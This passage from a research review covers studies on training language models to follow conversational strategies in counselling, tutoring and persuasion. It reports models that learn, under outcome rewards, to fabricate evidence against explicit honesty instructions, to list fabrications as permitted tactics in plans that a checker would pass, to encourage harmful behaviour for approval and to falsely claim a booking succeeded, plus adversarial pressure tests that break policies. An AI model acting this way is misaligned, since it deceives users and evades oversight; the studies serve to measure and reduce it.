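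*MIThinker* (2026) applies a similar idea to motivational interviewing. It trains a model to write a private thought before the counsellor's reply. The training sums three rewards: one for the thought's format, one for how well it matches a reference strategy and a reference reading of the client's state of mind, and one for how reasonable the thinking is, as scored by a model trained on human preferences. None of these rewards depends on whether the reply follows the thought.

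### Rewarding CBT skill and safety

Huang and colleagues scored what the model actually did over a whole conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B as a CBT therapist, with Gemma 3 4B playing patients from a pool of 13,093 profiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated each ten-message session on the CTRS and looked for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty with daily life. The reward is

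R = Σ (rating of skill i / 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety failures)

The sum covers nine of the scale's 11 skills. Huang and colleagues left out guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques because human raters agreed too little when rating them. GRPO then compared four sessions with the same patient and applied each session's result to every token the therapist had written. The turn that earned the reward can't be identified from one session, so the model has to learn this from many sessions.

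The weight of the safety penalty is unclear. Under the formula as written, ignoring a crisis lowers the reward as much as losing 0.6 of a point on one skill. A caption in the paper describes the reward as a weighted average, which would make the equivalent loss 5.4 points. The penalty did reduce safety failures, whose average rate was 38% before training, 43% after training without the penalty, and 13% after training with it.

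Huang and colleagues had several raters score sessions from before and after training on the nine skills. A score of 0.5 corresponds to "satisfactory" on the original scale.

| Rater | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which supplied the reward | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Two CBT practitioners | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One outside clinician | 0.19 | 0.69 |

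The other four rows make it unlikely that the whole gain comes from the model learning to score well with the judge that rewarded it. The two practitioners were co-authors, though they didn't know which sessions came from the trained model. The outside clinician rated only 20 sessions. Huang and colleagues also added CBT jargon to therapists' turns, and Claude's scores did not rise.

The average can't show whether the model chose better moves or carried them out better, but the scores for individual skills give some clues. In the practitioners' ratings, setting an agenda rose from 0.04 to 0.48 and homework from 0.01 to 0.36. A zero for agenda means the therapist did not set one, so the trained model was taking steps it used to skip. Understanding rose from 0.26 to 0.67, which probably reflects better execution.

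Retraining was not the only way to get much of this improvement. Huang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three alternatives, using Claude as the judge:

| Qwen3-4B | Nine skills | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human CBT transcripts | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Automatic rewriting of the prompt, no retraining | 0.49 | 0.34 |
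| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.17 |

Rewriting the prompt achieved nearly three quarters of GRPO's gain and did better than GRPO on homework. Part of GRPO's gain over the original model may therefore come from a weak starting prompt. GRPO may have outperformed DPO because it kept generating new sessions as the model improved, while DPO learned from sessions the original model had produced. Both methods used the same reward and about the same number of judged sessions.

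Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. A real therapist's remark may make sense in a long session, but a model that imitates such remarks one at a time won't necessarily fit an agenda, an exercise and homework into five turns.

Rater preference is an even less direct measure of adherence than a CTRS score. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained with empathy criteria that change with the context. When people expressed a preference, they chose its replies 51.5% of the time and those of two rival models about 24% each. Raters therefore judged its replies to be better, but the model could have achieved this without following any particular strategy more closely.

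### Training on general written rules

Developers also train their models to follow general rules, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) summarises one method, Constitutional AI. The model first criticises and revises its answers using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. It then judges its own outputs by the same principles, and those judgements serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

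*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their own developers' rules. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each rule. The developer's model answered them, and the same model judged whether each answer complied. The share judged compliant was 0.82 for Anthropic, 0.76 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google.

Google's figure may be weak evidence about training, because the rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers, so the figures don't measure how often models break rules in everyday use.

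Some failures came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked answers as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the instructions could have saved a life. A reward based on those judgements would train models to withhold the instructions. An operator who rewards a model for giving "no advice" could cause a similar problem unless the rule has an exception for emergencies.

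Later results for OpenAI's models are higher. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested them on 596 prompts that cover the text-only parts of the Model Spec.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer and also scored highest, so it may have favoured its own style. People reviewed the short rubric it received for each prompt, which limits this risk. Guo and Wolfe expected some improvement anyway, because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since training the older models. Most of the prompts are simple everyday requests. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a harder audit, which splits each of the two companies' documents into about 200 testable rules and puts models under pressure over several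 turns.

One rule in the Model Spec requires models to follow all applicable instructions from the developer and the user. Training on that rule probably helps a model obey an instruction such as "reflect and give no advice", even if nobody has trained it on MI. But an operator can't infer from an overall compliance rate of 87% how often the model will obey that particular instruction. In Guo and Wolfe's published example, the developer allows only one haiku per reply and the user asks for three. Checking whether a reply contains one haiku is much easier than checking whether it contains advice.

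### New clients, strategies and languages

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that training carries over to new clients. They tested their CBT model with two patient simulators not used in training. Training raised its average score across all 11 skills from 0.19 to 0.59 with one simulator and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other. The improvement therefore did not come only from exploiting quirks in the patients simulated by Gemma. But all the patients were simulated, and real clients may be less cooperative or less clear about their problems.

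Unwanted effects of training can also carry over to new topics. In *Rolling With Resistance*, the models trained to avoid confrontation lost sight of the client's goal more often in test conversations on topics that were absent from training.

Evidence on new strategies is more limited. Huang and colleagues' model improved greatly on the two skills left out of its reward. Its score for guided discovery, for example, rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with one of the new simulators. However, Claude was again the judge for this test, and a judge that rates a session highly overall may also give every skill in it a higher score.

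Zhao et al. and Zhou et al. tested their models on the same strategies they had used in training. A model trained on eight control codes can't be expected to understand a ninth, because an unfamiliar label doesn't define the strategy. Plain-language descriptions like those Chen et al. used would at least provide a definition. A simple experiment would be to leave one strategy out of training, describe it in the prompt, and compare the trained model's adherence with the original model's on the same prompt.

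None of these studies tests transfer between languages. Hu and colleagues trained and tested their models in Chinese, and only the human dialogues came from English. An operator who fine-tunes a model on English MI sessions and uses it in Chinese would need Chinese-speaking coders to check its replies.

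## What happens to strategy when training rewards only the result?

In TherapyGym, the reward depended on the therapist's technique, which a judge scored on skills such as setting an agenda. A charity or a sales team may care more about whether the listener donates, buys or changes their mind. An *outcome reward* depends only on such a result. It is convenient because nobody has to define good technique, but it rewards honest and dishonest arguments equally if they work equally well.

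### A prosecutor and a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and has the trial's fixed list of evidence in its prompt. Another plays the juror and receives only a summary of the case and whatever the prosecutor presents.

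1. The prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words.
2. The juror replies and states the probability that the defendant is guilty.
3. They do this twice more, and the prosecutor can respond to the juror's objections.
4. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the required format.

A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5. A "stubborn" one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

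The prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained on 1,121 of the trials for 100 steps with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played the juror and also labelled which of 42 strategies the prosecutor used in each game.

Wei and colleagues class 31 of the strategies as legitimate, including logical appeals and storytelling, and 11 as "misaligned". Some of the 11 distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence, and others put improper pressure on the juror. In "belief coercion", the prosecutor dictates what the juror should believe. In "procedural manipulation", the prosecutor misstates the rules, perhaps by shifting the burden of proof. The fixed list makes invented evidence much easier to detect than in an open debate, where a model can cite anything.

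The training made both models far more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average rise in belief in the defendant's guilt reached 0.86 for both, up from 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. The juror's belief started at 0.1, so it ended at about 0.96 on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter.

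In one trial, a constable found a sailor's missing clothes under a bed in a room that one of the defendants unlocked. After the first round, the juror puts the probability of guilt at 0.45 and points out that there is no confession. In the second round, the trained Qwen3-4B presents a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither is on the evidence list, and all the trials took place in 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

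The prosecutor's prompt included the sentence "Be honest about what you present," so the outcome reward trained the models to break an instruction they received in every game.

After training, both models also made substantially more fabricated claims in two tasks they hadn't been trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. Wei and colleagues took the tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels.

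### Why the easiest effective tactic wins

Suppose a prosecutor argues the same weak case four times against the stubborn juror. Three honest attempts raise the juror's belief by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The fourth invents a confession and raises it by 0.8. The group average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so GRPO gives the four attempts these scores:

| Attempt | Reward | Score relative to the group |
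|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Honest | 0.3 | −0.43 |
| Honest | 0.3 | −0.43 |
| Invented confession | 0.8 | +1.71 |

Training makes the invented confession more likely and all three honest arguments less likely, even though each argument moved the juror in the right direction.

An honest argument that raised the belief by 0.8 would earn the same reward. But the model can only learn from arguments it happens to produce, and a strong honest argument depends on the details of each case, while an invented confession works in almost any trial.

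Wei and colleagues found some evidence that honest methods could also persuade the juror. They analysed 8,800 games played with various prompts and measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, but several legitimate strategies, including logical appeals, also had positive associations. These are correlations, and a prosecutor often uses several strategies in one game, so they don't show how much any single strategy changed the juror's belief.

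The juror's instructions probably made fabrication especially rewarding. The juror was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. The stubborn juror also had to discount weak or circumstantial points. A made-up confession met the need for decisive proof, and the juror had no reason to doubt it. Fabrication would have been much less rewarding if the juror could have checked the evidence list.

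Rewarding only the result can also improve a model's methods. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, trained with reinforcement learning to persuade a larger Llama model, learned to include more information and calibrate its claims better. However, including more information doesn't necessarily make an argument more accurate.

The harm can also be much smaller than in the trials. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. They checked both models for five kinds of harmful content, and harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. When training also used the audience's comments, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8%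 to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches stayed below 3% for both. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the audience only chose between two short messages, whereas the juror kept asking for stronger proof.

### Telling the model what is forbidden

One possible remedy is to put the rules in the prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and strictly forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B.

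They also tried showing the models how to argue within the rules by fine-tuning each one on 614 games in which the judge had found no misaligned strategies. When GPT-5.4-mini had written the prosecutor's arguments in those games, the reduction was 45% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Qwen3-8B. When each model had written the arguments itself, the reductions were 19% and 27%, respectively.

These improvements faded once training with the outcome reward began. Within 100 steps the models had largely gone back to the forbidden tactics, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of them than models without guidance or demonstrations.

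The models sometimes named the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them in the reply. In an 1849 assault case, Qwen3-4B's plan for its last argument includes "No false claims or misrepresentation". In the argument itself, the model relies on a letter that isn't in the evidence, gives it a date, and claims that someone has checked it against estate records. The plan lists this letter under "evidence-based persuasion", a permitted strategy, so a checker that read only the plan would pass the reply.

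The model could describe a fabrication as evidence without acknowledging the conflict, so its plan was a much poorer guide to its behaviour than the announced moves in Wang's poker experiments.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the models recognised their own fabrications by collecting fabricated claims from different points in training and asking the models whether each was true according to the record. The models became worse at recognising the same fabrications as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked during a game than outside one. At least some of the fabrications therefore look more like errors than deliberate lies.

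Models given an extra training signal for recognising fabrications became almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as models trained on the outcome reward alone.

A similar gap between reasoning and behaviour appears in a setting closer to counselling. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from simulated users. Some of these users were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user.

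The model learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It encouraged those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An operator who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

### Penalising forbidden tactics

Wei and colleagues got better results by changing the reward. They kept the written rules in the prompt and subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game:

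reward = change in belief + format bonus − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

The table shows how the models changed over 200 steps of this training.

| | Misaligned strategies per game | Rise in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rules only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, rules only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −60.5% | +48.5% |

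All four versions became both more honest and more persuasive, but they missed much of the possible gain in persuasion. Training on the outcome reward alone had increased the rise in belief by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. The models that started with clean demonstrations reached a balance of persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on the same test.

In the case of the sailor's clothes, the penalised Qwen3-4B now argues from the clothes under the bed, the locked room and the defendants' false statements to the constable, instead of inventing a confession. This real evidence is enough to persuade the stubborn juror, whose belief still reaches 0.82 after two rounds.

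The penalty reduced improper pressure more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The size of the penalty may partly explain this. In the four-attempt example, subtracting 0.3 from the invented confession still leaves it with a reward of 0.5, more than any honest attempt receives. Telling the juror what to believe probably adds less than 0.3 to the reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain. The penalty also counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor who has invented one witness can invent five more without any further penalty.

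A penalty for each false claim might work better. A larger penalty might too, but it would also make the judge's mistakes affect training more. If the judge wrongly flagged an honest but forceful argument, the model would learn to avoid such arguments.

Abdulhai and colleagues penalised the effect on the listener instead of particular tactics. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, compares how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts before and after the conversation. In the house-viewing task, a Llama model trained to keep this measure low scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, but it also scored lower on achieving the seller's goal (0.40 compared with 0.53). This approach needs no list of forbidden tactics, but it would miss pressure that leaves the listener's factual beliefs unchanged.

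Blocking one tactic can also lead a model to adopt another. In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, a chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking system fails. The chatbot was trained on user approval and learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel given the weather. An operator who penalises advice could end up with a model that phrases its advice as questions.

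### Planners that settle on a few strategies

Outcome rewards can also narrow a model's repertoire when every available strategy is acceptable. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies four strategy planners in price negotiation, emotional support and charity persuasion. Each planner picks strategies for a system that talks to a simulated user, and a separate critic model judges whether the conversation has reached its goal.

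PPDPP and TRIP use reinforcement learning to learn which strategies succeed, and TRIP also tries to infer the user's state of mind. GDPZero explores possible continuations before each move, without a trained planner. DPDP uses a trained planner for routine moments and a search for harder ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues compared all four with simply asking a language model to choose the next strategy.

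They used B, the score for preference bias, and Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the choices are. If pᵢ is the share of turns that use strategy i, entropy is

E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Base-2 logarithms fit the published entropy values, so a planner that uses four strategies equally often has an entropy of 2. Zhou and colleagues' reward used the same measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1.

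| B / entropy | Asking GPT-4.1 directly | PPDPP | TRIP | GDPZero | DPDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 1.22 / 1.59 | 1.64 / 1.30 | 2.51 / 1.29 | 1.52 / 1.57 | 1.44 / 1.48 |
| Emotional support | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.61 / 1.28 | 1.80 / 1.20 | 1.20 / 0.61 | 1.32 / 1.04 |
| Charity persuasion | 1.02 / 2.08 | 2.92 / 0.26 | 1.51 / 1.39 | 1.20 / 1.91 | 1.20 / 1.94 |

The largest difference is in charity persuasion. GPT-4.1 alone had a B of 1.02 and an entropy of 2.08, while GPT-4.1 with PPDPP had a B of 2.92 and an entropy of 0.26. An entropy of 2.08 is slightly more varied than using four strategies equally often. A planner that used one strategy in 95.6% of turns and a second in the rest would have an entropy of 0.26.

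These figures compare two systems rather than one planner before and after training. Still, PPDPP and TRIP had a higher B and lower entropy than direct prompting in all nine combinations of task and language model, which included Llama 3 70B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Learning from simulated success therefore probably narrows a planner's choices.

The two search-based planners gave more mixed results. In emotional support, both had a lower B than direct prompting with all three language models. But a lower B doesn't always mean more variety, because B reflects only the choices that differ from the reference strategy, while entropy reflects all of them. With GPT-4.1, GDPZero lowered B from 1.38 to 1.20, but entropy also fell by more than half, from 1.32 to 0.61.

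### Why the simulated user matters most

To trace these preferences, Huang, Yang and colleagues varied which model played each role. Any of three models could play the system, the user or the critic, which gives 27 combinations per planner. With four planners and three tasks, they ran 324 experiments.

They then compared the mix of strategies in each pair of experiments. If P and Q are the two mixes and M is their average, the *convergence score* is

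1 − ½ [D(P‖M) + D(Q‖M)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind Meng and colleagues' adherence score. Two identical mixes score 1, and two mixes with no strategy in common score 0.

In negotiation, changing the simulated user gave convergence scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when only the system or the critic changed. In emotional support, changing the user lowered the scores to 0.1 to 0.3. The same planner could therefore learn very different strategies from different simulated users.

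The experiment shows that the simulated user strongly shapes which strategies the planner uses most. This makes sense because the user's replies determine what counts as success. If a simulated help-seeker cheers up whenever someone makes a suggestion, the critic will record progress and the planner will learn to make suggestions. A help-seeker played by another model might respond better to questions. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the planner relies on so few strategies, since a planner could adapt to each user and still use a wide range.

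Giving the simulated users different personalities didn't help. B was higher with personalities than without in all 36 combinations of planner, model and task, although the researchers' significance test found no reliable difference. They suggest a fixed personality makes a user more predictable and therefore easier to exploit.

Huang, Yang and colleagues also let the planners choose inappropriate strategies, such as threats in negotiation, shaming in charity persuasion, and minimising the problem or giving orders in emotional support. Over ten rounds of training, two planners chose these strategies more and more often, and their success rates often rose too. The critic counted an emotional-support conversation as a success if the help-seeker seemed to feel better or to have solved the problem by the end. This criterion favours quick solutions over helping people cope by themselves.

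The label "inappropriate" covers some fairly ordinary behaviour. In one published negotiation, the buyer says "$420 right now or no deal". This is classed as a threat, though many people would call it bargaining. The simulated seller lowers the price from $550 to $420. A real seller might have ended the conversation instead, and a planner trained on that response would have learned that pressure can fail.

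### Would people reward the same tactics?

The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on simulated listeners. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether real people changed theirs, and found only slight agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to novelty and emotion. A simulated juror may therefore find an invented handwriting expert more impressive than a person would.

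Hackenburg and colleagues tested a related method on real people. They trained a model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion, then had it choose the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn. With two Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The direction is the same as in the Old Bailey trials, but the effect is much smaller. The method also selects among drafts without retraining the model that writes them.

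False claims don't seem to explain why these listeners were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The selected replies in the main test contained more factual claims overall, and the errors may have been a by-product of that. The difference from the Old Bailey results makes sense, because British adults discussing politics can doubt what a chatbot tells them, while the juror was instructed to accept any evidence as true.

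Some of what models learn from simulated audiences also works on real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original. People preferred the trained model's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The result doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading descriptions.

The trained models were also small. Wei and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Qwen3-14B and found a similar pattern, but they didn't train a larger model. A stronger model might find good honest arguments more easily, or invent evidence that is harder to detect.

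Finally, most of the labels came from models. In Wei and colleagues' study, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model judge's verdicts on 30 games (kappa 0.81). But they were reviewing the judge's answers rather than labelling the games from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. None of the 30 games came from a model trained on the outcome reward alone, where fabrication was most common.

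The judge also supplied the penalties, so a tactic it failed to recognise would be neither penalised in training nor counted in the results. The results therefore probably overstate somewhat how well the penalties worked. The rise in fabrication is easier to trust, since anyone can check whether a confession or a surveillance video is on the evidence list.

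## Does adherence last through a long conversation or a treatment protocol?

A model that usually follows its instructions can still be unlikely to follow them in every reply of a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' test, InstructGPT used the prescribed strategy in 88% of its emotional-support replies. If each reply independently had an 88% chance of using the strategy, the chance that 15 replies in a row would all use it would be 0.88¹⁵, or about 15%. On average, nearly two of the 15 would fail. To have a 90% chance of using the strategy in all 15, the model would need a 99.3% chance of using it in each reply.

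### Lapses come in clusters

Real errors are not independent, partly because earlier slips influence later ones. Clients also differ in how often they press for advice, from never to every message, and a model that misreads an instruction at the start may misread it the same way each time.

The table shows three ways in which a model could follow a strategy in 88% of its replies.

| | Chance that all 15 replies conform | Average length of a lapse |
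|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 15% | 1.1 replies |
| A lapse tends to continue | 57% | 4.5 replies, if the conversation lasts that long |
| The model follows the strategy throughout or not at all | 88% | The whole conversation |

In the middle row, the model has a 97% chance of following the strategy after a reply that followed it, but only a 22% chance after a lapse. When lapses cluster like this, more conversations have none, but those that do have lapses contain more of them.

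*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) contains a clear example, although the instruction concerned language rather than strategy. A system prompt told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer only in French, while the user wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. The model replied in French 90% of the time in the first turn and between 81% and 87% of the time in each of the other seven. If errors at those rates were independent, at most about a third of conversations would have stayed in French throughout. In fact 78% did, close to the 81% maximum set by the weakest turn, so most of the failures must have occurred in the same few conversations. There were only 32 conversations, but the gap between a third and 78% is too large to be due to chance.

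Whether one lapse matters depends on the instruction. A counsellor who gives advice once can go back to reflecting, and the session may still be good motivational interviewing. But once a tutor reveals the answer, the student has seen it. Average adherence is therefore a reasonable measure for the counsellor, while the share of conversations with no lapses is better for the tutor. Neither measure is enough for a treatment protocol, because a model can avoid every forbidden move and still leave out a required step.

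### Do instructions fade?

The 15-reply calculation also assumes that the model is as reliable at the end of the conversation as at the start. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 1,400 simulated 50-turn conversations. The rules came from real chatbot conversations and covered style and format, such as using no pronouns or always being snarky. Simulated users stated a rule and then asked everyday questions, and a language model judged whether each reply followed it.

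When the user gave a single rule in the first turn, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last across 11 models. With three rules at the start, it fell by 38%. When the user added the rules one at a time, it fell by 63%, partly because a reply had to satisfy only one rule at the start but three at the end. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, accuracy fell by no more than 12% with a single rule but by 40% when the user added rules one at a time.

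In conversations where a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its initial level each time, even after 40 turns. A long history therefore doesn't stop a model from following an instruction it has just received, and operators might get a similar benefit from repeating the original instruction. However, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, so the effect of one reminder may not last.

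Strategies may fade at a different rate from the rules that Canaverde and colleagues tested. They removed rules on which their judges often disagreed, and "respond with a reflection" might have been one of those.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system designed to stop the fading without reminders in the conversation. It selects or compresses earlier turns but always keeps standing instructions in a separate block at the front. Removing that block cut the score for instruction adherence from 8.18 to 1.95. This is good evidence for protecting instructions when software shortens the history, but weaker evidence about ordinary fading, because without the block the model may not have received the instructions at all.

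Adherence can fade even when a method steers the model at every token. *DIAL* (2026) tested one such method over ten turns and found that, from the second turn on, scores were 0.65 lower than when the model received the same requests on their own. The method had been trained only on single replies, which may explain some of the fading. Including earlier conversation turns in its training raised the score at turn ten from 0.75 to at least 1.33.

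*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* tested increasing the model's attention to its system prompt. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, but there were so few conversations that the increase could be due to chance. As a side effect, the model talked about its instruction more often. In a separate test with single long replies, the share of replies that did this in their second half rose from 19% to at least 56%. A counselling model with the same problem might tell the client that it is supposed to be reflecting.

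### Length and pressure

In those tests, the user mostly went along with the rule. *IHDec* (2026) reports that adherence to system instructions falls furthest when users contradict them repeatedly over several turns. For example, a client might keep asking "But what should I do?" when the model has been instructed not to give advice.

In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of extra turns from the effect of pressure. They wrote 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries, containing 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. For example, one policy forbids an educational assistant from editing students' essays. The rules are specific to each business, and an ordinary safety filter flagged almost none of the forbidden requests as unsafe.

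They tested each rule in three ways. The user made a forbidden request straight away, made it after two to four permitted requests, or spent up to seven turns trying to get the model to break the rule, adapting to its answers. The table gives the share of rules or requests on which the model clearly failed.

| | Single request | After permitted requests | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
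| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

A few extra turns barely affected any model except Llama 3.1 8B. Pressure greatly raised every model's failure rate, but the last column also counts failures more strictly. The simulated user made five attempts to get the model to break each rule, and the model failed if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-4o would have failed in about 6% of them and Qwen3 8B in about 31%. Those rates are still many times higher than the rates for a single request.

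The low single-request violation rates also make the models look slightly more reliable than they are. They count only explicit violations, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate rises from 3.9% to 12.4% when borderline violations are included. Many of the rules were also easy to follow. GPT-4o clearly broke the rules in only 9.6% of replies even when it hadn't seen the policy.

The results under pressure depend on GPT-4.1's judgments, which agreed only moderately with human annotators' (kappa 0.51) in a small sample of GPT-4o's conversations. All six models also have successors, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

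### Tutors who must not give the answer

Tutoring is a good test of whether a model keeps following a strategy, because the strategy is clear and the user has a reason to resist it. The tutor has to guide the student with hints and questions, but the student may just want the answer.

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutor models 240 school maths problems with their solutions and told them not to reveal the final answer. They trained another model to play a student who keeps pressing for the answer. The table shows how often the tutor revealed it. In the second column, the tutor had to reason about how to guide the student before replying. In the third, a separate model call checked each draft reply, and another rewrote any draft that contained the answer.

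| | Instruction only | Reasoning first | Checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |

Reasoning and checking almost stopped two of the models from giving away the answer. Checking probably works better here than it would for counselling, because a program can search a draft for the correct number, but advice contains nothing equivalent to search for. Without either defence, GPT-5 was much better than the smaller models at withholding the answer, though some of its hints made the answer obvious. A measure based only on whether the final answer appears would count those hints as successes.

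The tutors often went many turns before giving in. In a version of the test with prewritten student messages, Qwen2.5 32B gave in during 46% of conversations, after an average of ten turns. A test that stopped at turn five would have made it look much more reliable.

*Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of failure, in which a tutor "collapsed" if it gave the answer, explained too much, stopped asking questions, ignored a misconception or abandoned its role. Qwen3-8B, prompted to stay Socratic, collapsed in 68% of maths dialogues in which the student kept asking directly for the answer, and the collapse typically came around the seventh or eighth turn. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the rate to 47%, and filtering the replies lowered it to 45%.

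Shao and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of good and collapsed replies, with extra weight on collapses early in a dialogue. A second part of the training kept the model's internal activations for the two kinds of reply apart. Together these lowered the collapse rate to 32% of dialogues, in a test that ran for at most 16 turns. The remaining collapses came later, after nine turns on average. Only 2% of dialogues contained excessive refusals, so the tutor didn't become firmer just by refusing to help.

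The model's activations began to shift towards those of a collapsed reply before the collapse. Software could perhaps use this shift as a warning and repeat the instruction in time. But the activations also depend on what the student has said, so the shift may partly reflect a pushy student rather than a tutor about to give in.

A tutor may also need ways to help other than withholding the answer. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared tutors that helped learners build a program. One tutor could only withhold the solution and eventually release it, and it released the full solution in one session in six. Another adjusted its help and asked about the decisions the learner had to make, and it gave away the solution in one session in 16. Learners also showed distress half as often with the second tutor. Releasing the solution was part of the first tutor's design, so these figures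 compare two strategies more than they measure how reliably a tutor followed its strategy.

An instruction for a counselling model could borrow this idea by including a response for when the client asks for advice, such as asking what they have already considered. It should also make clear whether the ban on advice still applies in that case. MI counsellors avoid *unsolicited* advice, so the ban may not be appropriate when the client has asked for it.

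### Wellbeing sessions with older adults

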